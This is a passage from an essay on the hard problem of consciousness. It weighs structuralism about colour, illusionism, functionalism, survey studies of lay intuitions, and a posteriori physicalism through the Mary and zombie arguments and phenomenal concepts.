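The lopsidedness reply is good, but it covers only swaps among the colours we have. If three people stand 3, 4 and 5 metres apart, the distances distinguish their positions, but three trees could stand in the same places. Similarly, someone might have wholly different qualities arranged in the same lopsided pattern. Lyre admits that he cannot rule this out as a bare possibility, though he regards it as excessive metaphysics. Scientists may reasonably ignore a difference that could never show up in anything people say or do, but ignoring it doesn't settle the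 third premise, which was about whether the relations between feelings are all there is to them.

Structuralism is also hard to apply to a very simple mind. An animal that could feel one kind of pain and nothing else would have a quality space with a single point, so its pain would have no relations to other feelings. If relations settle what a feeling is like, this pain would be like nothing in particular, and no different from the feeling of an animal that could only taste sweetness. A structuralist can accept this, perhaps adding that no real animal is so limited, but most people would expect the animal in pain to be much worse off.

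### The same structure without feelings

Paint factories use instruments that measure the light a surface reflects and calculate distances between colours in CIELAB. These distances have roughly the structure of human colour experience, yet nobody supposes that the instrument sees red. In an earlier study, Kawakita and colleagues applied the same method to colour ratings from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, and found a closer match. The model's ratings matched those of people with typical colour vision strikingly well. The researchers do not conclude that the model has colour experiences, and they treat a matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences.

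In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen attributes to Kawakita and colleagues the stronger hypothesis that people whose experiences have the same structure have identical experiences. He objects that language models can match our colour similarities without having any experiences, and that perhaps we can imagine zombies that do so too. This is a good objection to the stronger hypothesis, which some news reports suggested, but Kawakita and colleagues had rejected that hypothesis in their paper.

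Lyre's answer to the paint instrument is that seeing red requires both a place in the space of colours and some general mechanism that makes brain states conscious. His theory covers only the colour's place in that space, and he leaves open what the mechanism is. He accepts that structuralism "can never fully solve the hard problem".

So even if Lyre is right about colour, his theory bears on which feelings go with which brain states, not on why there are any feelings. Explaining the first would still be a considerable achievement. Levine asked why the brain process that a ripe apple causes goes with the look of red rather than the look of green. Lyre could answer that the process has the same place in the brain's map as red has among the colours. But this assumes that the map comes with experiences. To be a physicalist about experiences, Lyre also has to say that the map could not exist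 without them. He admits that he has no argument for this except that it fits the physicalist spirit of his theory.

### What makes it a structure of experience

Newman objected to Russell that any large enough collection of things has any structure you like. The objection applies to feelings too, and raises the question of what it means to say that experiences have a certain structure. We could take 93 smells, assign one to each colour in the experiment, and call two smells "close" whenever their colours are close. The smells would then have the structure of colour experience, even though this "closeness" has nothing to do with how they smell.

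Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, proposes a stricter definition, on which a relation belongs to the structure of experience only if there is something it is like for the relation to hold, and this comes and goes with the relation as experiences change. For example, two similar shades of red still look alike if both change to similar shades of blue, but not if only one changes to green. Similarity therefore meets the definition, but my invented closeness between smells does not, because nothing in how two smells seem would appear or disappear with it.

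Kleiner sees a possible weakness in this approach, since the changes that preserve a relation may not identify it uniquely. For example, the only way to rearrange a whole asymmetric space without disturbing its relations is to leave everything where it is, whatever those relations are.

The vocabulary of the definition matters more for the third premise. The definition begins with feelings and adds a felt likeness between them. By Chalmers's definition, "These two reds look alike" is not a structural truth, even though it is about a relation, because "look alike" describes how things feel. A structuralist could replace "look alike" with "produce similar activity in V4" and get a structural truth. But we would then need a reason to think that similar activity in V4 feels like anything, and Lyre's theory does not supply one. Structuralists have shown that much of what we know about colours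 is relational, but they have not yet shown that the third premise is false.

### An argument from the symmetries of physics

In *Asking physics about physicalism, zombies, and consciousness* (2024), the physicist Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica uses a fact about how physicists describe the world to argue that structure could not be enough for a mind. He defines physicalism as the view that any two systems with the same structure and dynamics are alike in every relevant way, including how conscious they are.

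In quantum mechanics, the state of a system is like an arrow of length 1 in a space with a vast number of dimensions. Physicists describe the arrow by choosing a set of axes and listing its coordinates. An arrow with the coordinates (1, 0) on one set of axes can have the coordinates (0.6, 0.8) on another, and its length is still 1 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Each choice of axes goes with a choice of basic quantities, such as the positions of particles. Stoica holds that we cannot tell from the structure or the laws which quantities are the positions, and that we know this only by comparing the theory with what we observe.

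1. The cook believes that the stove is hot, and it is hot. The structure of the cook's brain records this belief.
2. In another possible state of the world, the cook's brain has exactly the same structure but the stove is cold.
3. There is a change of axes that leaves the laws as they are and gives the actual state the description that the other state had. In the new quantities, the actual world contains a pattern with the structure of the cook's brain, which records that the stove is hot, while the quantity that plays the part of the stove's temperature has the value for cold.
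4. If structure were enough for a mind, this pattern would be a mind too, and so would similar patterns for every other temperature.
5. The cook could not tell from the inside which of these minds was the cook's own, so the belief about the stove would be no better than a random guess.
6. We do know things about stoves. Therefore some of these patterns have no minds, and structure is not enough.

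Stoica concludes that the patterns without minds are zombies. He thinks one set of quantities is special because sentience is part of its nature, and that all physical properties depend on this. He claims to have refuted functionalism, illusionism and Tegmark's mathematical universe, among other views.

Functionalists can dispute the fourth step by saying that a mind needs parts that affect their neighbours in space, and that a pattern in scrambled quantities has no such parts, just as my list of smells has no real closeness. Stoica would answer that if we single out space, we have already gone beyond structure. That is a strong answer to Tegmark, who thinks that only structure exists, but a much weaker one to physicalists who believe that particles really have positions and don't really have the scrambled quantities. Lyre, for example, takes spatial and temporal relations for granted. The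 fifth step is also open to question, because it gives equal weight to every possible redescription of the world.

Unlike Lyre's theory, Stoica's argument concerns whether a system has any feelings at all. But at most it shows that something besides structure picks out the real quantities, and this need not be sentience. If positions are real and the scrambled quantities only redescribe them, the extra patterns are not zombies, because there are no extra beings to lack feelings. We would need the same distinction between real quantities and redescriptions to say where a volcano is in a lifeless universe. Stoica says that his results "make no proposal to explain consciousness".

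## Whether anything is left to explain once the functions are explained

Lyre has no argument that a brain which mirrors the similarities between colours must feel anything. Many physicalists think he doesn't need one, because explaining everything that pain does explains pain. They think anyone who still asks why it hurts is making a mistake. Functionalists say such a person has misunderstood the word "pain", and illusionists say introspection has misled them.

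### Pain as a role

Early geneticists used the word "gene" for whatever passes hereditary traits from parents to offspring. By the 1950s molecular biologists had found that stretches of DNA do this, and nobody then asked why the DNA comes with genes. The philosopher David Armstrong thought mental words work similarly. "Pain", on his view, means the state that injury normally causes and that normally makes us pull away, complain and avoid the cause in future, so a physiologist who finds the state of the cook's nervous system that fits this description has found the pain.

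Analytic functionalism is the view that our words for feelings, by definition, refer to states that perform certain functions. If it is true, the idea of a zombie is a contradiction, like the idea of an animal that has no genes but whose DNA does everything genes do. Mary would also learn no new fact when she first sees red. She would gain at most an ability, such as recognizing or imagining red.

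In 1970 Nagel objected that Armstrong's theory, which defines mental states by their causes and effects, leaves it "a complete mystery" why anyone has ever worried about other minds. We can usually tell whether other people are in such states, but philosophers worry about whether those people feel anything. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, applies the point to the hard problem. If "pain" meant a causal role, asking why the burn hurts would be the same as asking what detects the damage and moves the hand, so the two questions should puzzle us equally.

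A functionalist can answer that people do not always see what their own concepts imply. The decimal 0.999… means the number that 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on approach, which is 1. Many students who accept this definition still feel that 0.999… falls a little short of 1, but a teacher can show them that the gap would have to be smaller than every positive number, so there is none. Nobody has produced a similar demonstration for pain, and without one Nagel's objection counts heavily against the claim about meaning.

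### The comparison with life

In the 1990s Dennett made an argument that does not depend on what "pain" means. He imagined a vitalist, someone who thinks that physics and chemistry cannot account for living things, talking to modern biologists. The vitalist admits that they have explained reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, but he calls these the easy problems of life and says that the hard problem is life itself. He is confused, because being alive consists of doing such things. Dennett expected that once neuroscientists had explained attention, memory, speech and the rest, anyone who asked them to explain consciousness as well would look just as confused.

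Dennett also suggested why the request seems reasonable now. The American magician Ralph Hull had a card trick called "The Tuned Deck", which other magicians watched again and again without working it out. Hull was doing several familiar tricks, switching to another whenever a rival took steps to rule one out. The name had led the magicians to look for a single new trick. Dennett suspected that the phrase "the hard problem" similarly makes people look for one more thing to explain when they have only a collection of separate tasks.

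Chalmers replies that vitalists had a different doubt, which was whether any mechanism could do what living things do. They did not think that someone could explain all of that and still leave out life. In 1891, the German biologist Hans Driesch shook apart the two cells of a young sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete but smaller larva. He came to believe that no machine could do this, since half a machine does not build a whole one, and he proposed that something non-physical guides development. Biologists have since found that each cell carries a full set of genes and that the cells of an embryo signal to one another. This answers Driesch, because he wanted to know how an embryo does something. Vital spirit was part of a proposed explanation, whereas feelings, Chalmers says, are among the things we want to explain.

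Du Bois-Reymond's career supports Chalmers. He thought that nobody would ever explain feeling, yet he was one of the leading opponents of vitalism in Germany. So a person can doubt that feeling will be explained without sharing the vitalists' doubt that mechanisms can explain life. Dennett would say that du Bois-Reymond was wrong to think there was something further to explain, but to make that convincing, he needs to explain how an intelligent person could make that mistake.

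### Feelings as an illusion

The British philosopher Keith Frankish thinks that introspection misrepresents what goes on in the brain. When a cook burns a hand, brain processes register the damage and prepare a response. When the cook pays attention to these processes, they seem to have a private quality, the hurting, that no description could convey. Frankish, who calls his view illusionism, holds that nothing has such a quality. On his view, scientists therefore need to explain why we are so sure that the quality exists, not how neurons produce it.

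Some philosophers think it makes no sense to say that feelings only seem to exist. A magician can seem to saw a woman in half without doing so, but if something seems to someone to hurt, it does hurt. Kripke likewise held that anything that feels like pain is pain. Illusionists answer that "it seems to hurt" can mean either that someone has a painful feeling, which illusionists deny, or that someone is disposed to judge that there is one, which they accept. They hold that this judgement need not feel like anything.

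Chalmers rejects illusionism, but he agrees that this answer makes it coherent. In his example, most of us would say that we see everything in front of us in detail, but he thinks we do so only in part of the visual field. To make this mistake, we need only judge that there is detail at the edges, not experience it. An illusionist extends this explanation to every experience. *On a Confusion About Which Intuitions to Trust* (2017) makes a related criticism of Kripke, that he overlooked the difference between having a feeling and having cognitive access to it, so that one can think about it and report it. If one can occur without the other, a feeling may not be quite as its owner takes it to be.

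Many illusionists make a milder claim, that feelings exist but lack some property they seem to have, such as being non-physical or impossible to describe. Chalmers thinks this does not solve the hard problem, because the problem requires only that there is something it is like to be the cook. Illusionists who want to eliminate the problem must deny even that, which means denying that anyone has ever felt pain. Chalmers finds it more obvious that people feel pain than that any philosophical argument for illusionism is sound.

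Illusionists can reply that they predicted this reaction. If introspection misleads us thoroughly enough, illusionism will seem absurd even if it is true. Chalmers accepts the prediction, but says that his evidence is the pain, not how obvious he finds it. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish writes that the intuition is potent, but that while we know so little about the neuroscience of consciousness, the rational policy is to distrust it and pursue illusionist research. That is a good reason to do the research, which would be useful even if feelings are real, but a much weaker reason to believe that the cook's hand does not hurt.

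### Why people say there is a problem

Everyone in this dispute has to explain why people find consciousness puzzling. Chalmers calls this the meta-problem of consciousness. People say things like "no physical theory could explain this pain", and if physics is causally complete, these statements have full physical causes. The meta-problem is therefore strictly one of the easy problems. To avoid assuming an answer to the hard problem, the explanation must not mention feelings.

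Nobody has a complete explanation, but several researchers have proposed something like the following. A brain has to keep track of some of its own states to control them and tell other people about them. Recording the activity of billions of cells would be wasteful, so it keeps a simplified model, with the equivalent of an entry such as "sharp pain, left palm, getting worse" and nothing about the cells involved. The entry doesn't divide the pain into parts, so the pain seems simple to the cook. Nothing in a textbook on neurons resembles the entry, so the pain also seems to be something other than neurons. The American neuroscientist Michael Graziano has developed a theory along these lines, in which the brain models its own attention. A zombie cook would have the same model and hold the same opinions about pain.

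### The debunking argument

Suppose that neuroscientists fill in the details and the explanation works. Illusionists could then argue as follows.

1. A correct explanation of why we believe that we have feelings is independent of whether we have them.
2. If the correct explanation of a belief is independent of whether the belief is true, the belief is not justified.
3. Therefore our belief that we have feelings is not justified.

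Philosophers have used the same form of argument against belief in God and in objective moral truths. They argue, for example, that if natural selection would have made us disapprove of cruelty whether or not it is wrong, our disapproval is no evidence that it is wrong.

The argument depends on what "independent" means. A physicist could explain why the cook believes there is a table in the kitchen by describing particles, light and nerve cells, without using the word "table". The belief is still justified, because some of those particles make up the table. So explaining our beliefs about feelings without mentioning feelings is not enough to show that those beliefs are unjustified. Chalmers argues that the second premise is plausible only if feelings neither cause nor make up any of the processes in the explanation. Then a physicalist who thinks that pain is a brain process can reject the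 first premise, because the process that makes the cook say "it hurts" may be the pain.

The argument is more threatening to dualists, particularly those who think that feelings have no effects. Chalmers answers on their behalf that we are directly acquainted with our feelings, and that this justifies our beliefs about them whatever caused those beliefs. He admits that if the brain would have produced the same convictions without any feelings, it seems an uncomfortable coincidence that they are true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, mocks the idea that physics alone makes Chalmers write papers on consciousness, which then turn out to be right by "a separate and additional miracle". Chalmers prefers the view that feelings play a causal role in producing our convictions, but he concedes that nobody has yet worked out how.

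Some scientific theories of consciousness face the same difficulty. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory bases consciousness on integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole. According to the theory, a computer with no integrated information could run an exact simulation of a conscious brain. The simulation would claim to have feelings just as the brain does, so integrated information does not seem to explain why anyone makes the claim.

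The debunking argument may also undermine too much. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees with Frankish that physicalists must be illusionists, but rejects physicalism partly because he thinks illusionism removes the basis of our physical picture of the world. Physicists arrived at that picture by observation, which seems to involve experience. Illusionists can reasonably answer that science requires only reliable detection. A thermometer detects heat without feeling warm, and on their view a physicist's brain can read the thermometer and revise a theory in much the same way. Tartaglia also objects that illusionism leaves our judgements about consciousness without a rational basis. This is harder to answer, because illusionists ask us to give up one of our most confident judgements on the basis of philosophical premises we are much less confident in.

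Solving the meta-problem might not settle any of this. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, points out that each main position can account for what people say about consciousness, and thinks we have no way to tell which account is correct.

### Matter and form

Hylomorphists, whose name comes from the Greek words for matter and form, think the mistake lies in our idea of matter. William Jaworski defends this view in *Hylomorphism and the Construct of Consciousness*. He begins with Aristotle, who thought that a human body contains earth, which tends to fall, and fire, which tends to rise. Left to themselves, these would separate, but Socrates stays in one piece and remains Socrates while the materials in him change. Jaworski's explanation is that Socrates constantly organizes the materials that compose him. He counts this organizing as a basic principle of nature,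 alongside the materials.

On this view, seeing is also an organized activity. As Socrates moves around a ripe tomato, it looks red in one place, greyish in another and nearly white where the light strikes it. By following these changes, he learns that it is red all over. A complete account would describe the powers of Socrates and the tomato, the parts of each that are involved, and how their activities fit together. Jaworski holds that such an account would explain everything about the experience, including what it is like. It might not enable a person blind from birth to imagine red, but he thinks this shows only that the account cannot communicate everything it explains. He concludes that people who see a hard problem have already assumed that hylomorphism is false.

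It is not clear that hylomorphists have explained feelings, because someone can accept that seeing is an organized activity and still ask why it feels like anything. Calling the account complete does not answer that question. Hylomorphists also face Carroll's challenge to anyone who adds to known physics. If the organizing changes how the particles in Socrates move, they should say how, especially as chemists already explain what holds a body together by the electrical forces between its atoms. If it changes nothing, it is hard to see what it explains. If Jaworski is right, organization is a further basic principle, so the laws that govern the particles do not explain feelings on their own.

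### What people think science can explain

Dennett, Frankish and Chalmers all assume that many people find feelings hard to fit into the physical world. Psychologists and philosophers have begun to test whether many people do.

Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018), in *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, asked 317 people to rate on a seven-point scale whether science could one day fully explain each of 46 psychological phenomena, such as reaching for objects, having headaches and falling in love. Some participants also rated how far each phenomenon involved a subjective experience that only the person having it can know. Phenomena rated higher on subjective experience tended to be rated less explainable by science, with a correlation of −0.67. The complexity of a phenomenon had almost no correlation with how explainable people thought it was (−0.06).

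In a follow-up with 218 people, the researchers separated the ideas in that question. The best predictor of doubts about science was that outsiders cannot know for certain that a person is having the experience. After they controlled for this and for introspection, whether a phenomenon had "a 'feeling' of what it is like" predicted nothing more. So the participants may have doubted that scientists can observe private states, which is different from doubting that physics can explain them. People were also not very pessimistic. The average rating for 92 phenomena was 4.76 among 317 people online and 4.83 among 299 Berkeley students, on a scale where 4 is neutral.

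Díaz, in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, compared pain with water. In the first study, 58 people read that every pain involves activity in a brain region called the dorsal posterior insula, and that every sample of water consists of H₂O. On a six-point scale, their average agreement was 4.38 both that the brain activity fully explains pain and that H₂O fully explains water. About 79 per cent agreed that the feeling of pain "is just" the brain activity. A second study, with 64 people, produced similar percentages, although people agreed somewhat less about pain than about water.

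Another 60 people read a version that contrasted subjective feelings with objective brain activity and called their relationship controversial. Agreement that brain activity fully explains pain fell to 47 per cent. Of the 26 people who denied that pain is just brain activity, many wrote that the science was incomplete rather than that pain was something more. In the last study, with 119 people, those who had a lower opinion of the science saw more of a gap. Díaz concludes that people who see a problem attribute it to the science, and that there is probably no hard problem.

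The first conclusion is plausible for many of the participants, but the second does not follow. People who agree that a brain region "fully explains" pain may mean only that activity there causes it. They may also have trusted a text that seemed to report settled science, as they did about water. Díaz tested whether people's own experience influenced them, but the test used statements such as "I can feel close to someone, even in moments of silence", which have little to do with noticing what pain is like.

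Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that lay people mostly agreed that a robot could see red but denied that it could feel pain, whereas most philosophers denied both. They inferred that lay people lack the philosophers' concept of feeling, which covers seeing red as well as pain. Sytsma and Ozdemir extended the work across cultures in *No Problem* (2019) and reached a similar conclusion. Chalmers's explanation of the lay answers is that "seeing red" can also mean merely detecting red, which a robot can do.

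### Whether the mind seems separate from the body

Psychologists also disagree about where the intuition of a gap comes from. Berent (2023), in *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, traces it to two habits of thought. One is intuitive dualism, an unspoken tendency to treat minds, especially knowledge and beliefs, as separate from bodies. The other is essentialism, the belief that living things have an inner essence, which people tend to locate in the body.

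In one of her experiments, 57 people read either about Mary or about Susan, a painter of roses who takes a course in the science of colour. They rated Mary's first sight of a red rose as transformative and likely to show up in a brain scan, and Susan's new knowledge as neither. In another experiment, 29 people thought a rose Mary saw consciously would be more likely to show up than one flashed too briefly for her to notice. The more transformative they thought the conscious experience was, the more likely they thought it was to appear in her brain.

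Berent (2024), in *Consciousness isn't "hard"*, argues that if Mary's story convinces us because her experience seems non-physical, people should have expected her brain not to change when she sees the rose. She adds that consciousness seems non-physical in the zombie story but physical in Mary's, and that such unstable intuitions cannot show what consciousness is. But Chalmers thinks that laws of nature tie every feeling to a brain state, so he too would expect Mary's brain to change. People can believe that an experience shows up in the brain without believing that it is a brain process. Berent acknowledges that her predictions go beyond what Chalmers said.

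Intuitive dualism is itself disputed. Hibbert (2022), in *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural*, describes a study by Berent and Rachel Theodore which found that autistic people are more likely than others to see mind and body as one. Berent takes this as evidence that dualism arises naturally in other people and is not just a product of culture. The cross-cultural data in *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs* count against this view, suggesting that people judge by default that mental states end when the body dies.

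Professional philosophers, who have thought about the question for longer, are divided too. The 2009 figures come from an early draft of *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* and the published results of that year's PhilPapers survey. The 2020 figures come from the later survey.

| What philosophers accept or lean towards | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The mind is physical | 56% | 52% |
| The mind is not physical | 27% | 32% |
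| Zombies are inconceivable | 16% | 16% |
| Zombies are conceivable but impossible | 36% | 37% |
| Zombies are possible | 23% | 24% |

Analytic functionalism implies that zombies are inconceivable, but only about one philosopher in six holds that they are. Most physicalists therefore seem to prefer another reply to the hard problem. In 2020 about 5 per cent of philosophers accepted eliminativism about consciousness, the option closest to Frankish's view.

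### From the origin of a belief to its truth

If a passenger believes, because of a childhood fright, that a plane is unsafe, the belief is no evidence about the plane's safety either way, and somebody has to inspect the plane to find out. Similarly, if Berent is right about intuitive dualism, we should give less weight to the bare feeling that pain cannot be physical. We would still have to examine Levine's and Chalmers's arguments, which do not depend on how many people share the feeling.

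Those arguments do rely on judgements at some points, though, so evidence about where those judgements come from matters. One is the judgement that someone could know everything about the cook's nerves and still sensibly wonder whether the burn hurts. Eugen Fischer and Sytsma argue in *Zombie Intuitions* that people's judgements about whether zombies are conceivable change with the wording, because a word's most familiar meaning affects what people infer from it. If so, philosophers who rely on such judgements should check that they survive a change of words. Levine's comparison of pain with boiling water does not use the word "zombie", so it is less open to this criticism.

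These surveys cast no doubt on the belief that the burn hurts, which is separate from the belief that physics cannot explain why it hurts. Most of the surveys take the first belief for granted. To overturn it, illusionists would have to do more than trace the source of people's opinions. Chalmers says they need to explain how a mind without feelings could be like this, and admits that realists have no satisfactory answer to the charge of coincidence. More surveys will not supply the illusionists' explanation, because if the first premise of the debunking argument is true, respondents would give the same answers whether or not anything had ever hurt them.

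## Whether feelings can be physical although no one can deduce them

In the 2020 survey, more philosophers called zombies conceivable but impossible than gave any other answer. That answer suits physicalists who think that the cook's pain is a process in the brain, that nothing could have the process without the pain, and that nobody could learn this by reasoning alone, just as nobody could learn that way that water is H₂O. Philosophers call this view "a posteriori physicalism", since "a posteriori" describes knowledge that depends on observation. Its defenders can agree with Levine that physics leaves a gap in our understanding, and with Broad that the archangel could not work out the smell of ammonia, but they deny that feelings must therefore be non-physical.

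### Mary and Fred

Frank Jackson's story about Mary is the best-known attempt to argue from this gap that feelings are not physical. In *The Qualia Problem* (Jackson 1982), Mary is a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She specializes in vision and learns everything physical about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky, including how light of certain wavelengths leads someone to say "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

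1. Before Mary leaves the room, she knows every physical fact.
2. When she first sees red, she learns a fact that she did not know.

Therefore some facts are not physical.

*Jackson quotes* (University at Buffalo, 2009) includes Jackson's 1986 version of the Mary story, in which she also knows a completed physics and every functional role. Jackson remarks there that when she sees red she will not say "ho, hum". Knut Nordby, a Norwegian scientist who studied colour vision but could see no colours himself, came close to her situation in real life.

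Jackson also makes the argument without a strange upbringing. He imagines Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two piles every time because he sees two colours where other people see one. The two colours look as different to him as yellow and blue. Physiologists could learn exactly how his eyes and brain separate the two groups of wavelengths, and we would still want to know what the extra colour looks like.

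A posteriori physicalists accept that Mary learns something, but think she learns an old fact in a new way. Someone who knows that Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri can later learn that Mark Twain was born in Missouri. Her new belief is about the same man and the same birth. Similarly, on their view, Mary already knew all about the brain state people are in when they see red, and she now has a new way of thinking about it.

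In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson later rejected his own argument, but for a different reason. Mary's new knowledge has purely physical causes, and he thinks our opinions should not go beyond what the best account of their causes requires. He concludes that she learns nothing beyond the physical, and that enough physical information would in principle let her deduce what red is like. He thinks it seems otherwise because seeing is an unusual way of getting information. We can see at a glance that something is round, but we have to compare things to find out that it is the second-largest object in the room. In his view, when we experience red we learn about complicated relations and functions at a glance, and so we mistake them for an inner quality.

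The point about causes does not show that Mary could have deduced what red looks like. If she has only found a new way of thinking about a brain state, her new thought has purely physical causes too. So Jackson's reason for giving up dualism does not favour his kind of physicalism over the a posteriori kind.

### Zombies, P and Q

Chalmers states the zombie argument in a general form. Let P be the complete microphysical truth about the universe, covering every particle and field at every place and time. Let Q be some truth about feelings, such as that the cook's burn hurts.

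1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.

Therefore physicalism is false.

Few people dispute the claim about what physicalism requires. If everything is physical, then the physical facts guarantee that the burn hurts, and nothing could share all those facts and lack the pain. (Q has to say that a feeling exists, not that one is absent. A physicalist can allow that some other universe contains everything physical in ours and a few ghosts as well.)

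Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, counts a claim as conceivable only if no amount of reasoning could rule it out, which requires more than that nobody has noticed a contradiction. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as prime, and mathematicians took more than two centuries to show that he was wrong. The number equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, so his claim was never conceivable in this sense.

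A physicalist might hope that the idea of a zombie, like the idea of Mersenne's prime, contains a contradiction that someone will eventually find. To find it, someone would have to show that feelings follow from structure and function. A posteriori physicalists don't need this hope, because they accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible.

People who think feelings are physical although no one can deduce them can use Kripke's view of identities as a model. He held that identities are necessary even when people need observations to discover them. On that view, it seems both conceivable and impossible that water is not H₂O. If pain is identical in the same way to whatever process neuroscientists settle on, then zombies are also both conceivable and impossible.

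### Identity or law of nature?

Chalmers objects that identifying pain with process B is not like identifying water with H₂O. He thinks that someone who knew P could work out that water is H₂O, though Block and Stalnaker disagree. Nobody claims to be able to work out from P that process B is pain, and a posteriori physicalists say that nobody ever could. We would then have to add the identity of pain and process B to our theory of the world as a basic principle, because nothing else in the theory implies it.

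Chalmers says the only other principles of this kind are the fundamental laws of physics. Physicists call a connection a law when they can't derive it from anything deeper, and a law connects two different things. So he thinks the a posteriori physicalist has found what looks like a law connecting brains and feelings and has called it an identity, mostly to save physicalism. He describes the move as "more akin to theft than to honest toil".

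No experiment could tell whether B is pain or a law ties pain to B, because either way everyone with B has pain. But the causal argument gives physicalists a reason to prefer the identity. That makes the identity less arbitrary than Chalmers suggests, though it gives us no more insight into why B should be pain.

### If the lakes held XYZ

Chalmers also replies, more ambitiously, that even water does not show that something conceivable can be impossible. His reply depends on describing one imaginary case in two ways. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a liquid, XYZ, that looks, tastes and behaves like water but has a completely different chemical composition. The case is a possible world, meaning a complete way that things could be, in which XYZ fills the lakes and falls as rain.

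Suppose this world turns out to be ours, and chemists discover that all the earlier analyses were mistaken and the liquid in our lakes is XYZ. We would have to conclude that water is XYZ, not H₂O. Chalmers calls this "considering the world as actual."

If the chemists are right that water is H₂O, we can still ask what would have been the case if XYZ had filled the lakes. According to Kripke, the lakes would have held no water, only something that resembled it, and water would still have been H₂O. Chalmers calls this considering the XYZ world as counterfactual.

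So "water is not H₂O" is true of the XYZ world if we consider that world as actual, but false if we consider it as counterfactual. When we conceive that water is not H₂O, we are imagining something possible, since nothing rules out lakes of XYZ. Our only mistake is to describe those lakes as containing water. Chalmers thinks that in all of Kripke's examples we likewise imagine something possible but misdescribe it.

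| What we can conceive | The possible world behind it |
|---|---|
| Water is not H₂O | XYZ fills the lakes |
| Heat is not the motion of molecules | Something else makes people feel warm |
| The evening star is not the morning star | Two different objects shine in the evening and the morning |

He generalizes from these examples, claiming that whenever we can conceive of something, some possible world makes it true when we consider that world as actual. Philosophers call the argument that follows "two-dimensional" because it keeps track of both ways of considering a world.

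1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If so, "P is true and Q is false" holds of some possible world considered as actual.
3. If it does, then either it also holds of some world considered as counterfactual, or Russellian monism is true.
4. If it holds of some world considered as counterfactual, materialism is false.

Therefore materialism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Russellian monism, the view that what lies beneath physical structure also helps to make up feelings, comes up because the argument has a loophole. The world in question, W, has the physics described by P and no pain when considered as actual. Materialism is false if W also fits that description when considered as counterfactual, because then our physical facts could have existed without our feelings.

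Anything that feels like pain to someone is pain, whereas XYZ, a substance that resembles water, can pass for water without being water. So if a possible world W contains no pain when considered as actual, it also contains none when considered as counterfactual.

Physical terms such as "mass" might instead work like "water" and refer to whatever plays the role of mass in our world. W might then contain pseudo-mass, which obeys the same equations as mass but has a different underlying nature. W would not be a physical duplicate of our world, so its lack of feelings would not refute materialism. But W would still have all the structure that our physicists describe, so the feelings in our world would have to depend on what underlies that structure, as Russellian monists believe.

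A posteriori physicalists who reject Russellian monism have to deny that W is possible. They must say zombies are conceivable, as lakes of XYZ are, but that in this one case no possible world corresponds to what we conceive. Chalmers calls this kind of necessary connection between brains and feelings a "strong necessity". He thinks there are no other examples, and that philosophers invented this one to save a theory.

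Physicalists can reply that Chalmers has generalized from examples in which we think of something by one of its accidental features. We think of water as the clear liquid in the lakes, and another liquid could have been there, which leaves room for the XYZ world. If we think about pain in a way that doesn't rely on an accidental feature, we should not expect a leftover world for pain. *The two-dimensional argument against materialism and its semantic premise* treats a criticism of this kind as the most influential one. To make it convincing, physicalists need to explain how we do think about pain.

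### A thought with a pain in it

For the reply about Mary, the physicalist also needs an account on which she can think of her brain state without going through some further property of it. A reader who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens usually learns other facts too, such as that Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. The reader had two ways of thinking about the man because she knew two sets of facts about him. Similarly, if Mary thinks of her brain state through how it feels, then how it feels looks like a further fact, which she didn't know in her room.

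A "phenomenal concept" is a concept of a feeling that we gain by having the feeling. The "phenomenal concept strategy" is the attempt to trace the gap to these concepts rather than to the feelings themselves. As Papineau notes, dualists also accept that we have such concepts, but they think the concepts refer to something non-material.

Brian Loar developed the strategy in 1990, and Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, explains it with a cactus. A hiker can learn to recognize a kind of cactus, and think of it as "one of those", without knowing any botany. A botanist has a theoretical concept of the same cactus, and having either concept isn't enough to know that the other applies to the same plant. Loar thought that phenomenal concepts are like the hiker's, except that the hiker recognizes the cactus by an effect it has, how it looks to people, while we recognize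 a pain by the pain itself. *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts* raises the objection that Loar never explains why a phenomenal concept and a physical concept should pick out the same thing.

*In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) defends a more detailed account. On this account, most concepts can consist of any brain activity that has the right connections to what they refer to, so the cook's concept of a stove doesn't have to resemble a stove. Phenomenal concepts are an exception. When the cook attends to the burn and thinks "this hurts", the pain is literally part of the thought, and the thought is about pain because it contains pain. Papineau compares this with quotation marks, which let us refer to a word by putting them around it. In his version the thought has the form "that state: ___", with the state itself in the blank. Thoughts about yesterday's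 pain, or someone else's, contain no pain, but Balog thinks they depend on thoughts that do.

On this account, Mary could not think such a thought about red while she was in her room, because it includes an experience of red and she had never had one. Once she sees the tomato she can, and her thought is about a brain state she has read about for years.

The account also explains why zombies are conceivable. The cook's thought contains a pain but no description of what pain does or what it is made of, so nothing in a complete description of the cook's nerves could contradict the thought "all that happened, but this was missing". The explanatory gap arises in much the same way, because we can grasp what pain is like without knowing what it does, and so information about what nerves do cannot explain what pain is like.

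If this is right, a purely physical creature with such concepts would be just as puzzled about its feelings as we are. Balog uses this to challenge a principle dualists rely on, that a gap in what we can deduce always reveals a gap in nature. Dualists are supposed to know this principle by reasoning alone, so it should have no conceivable exceptions. But a physical world whose inhabitants think about their feelings in the way Balog describes seems conceivable, and it seems to be an exception.

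### Zombie Mary
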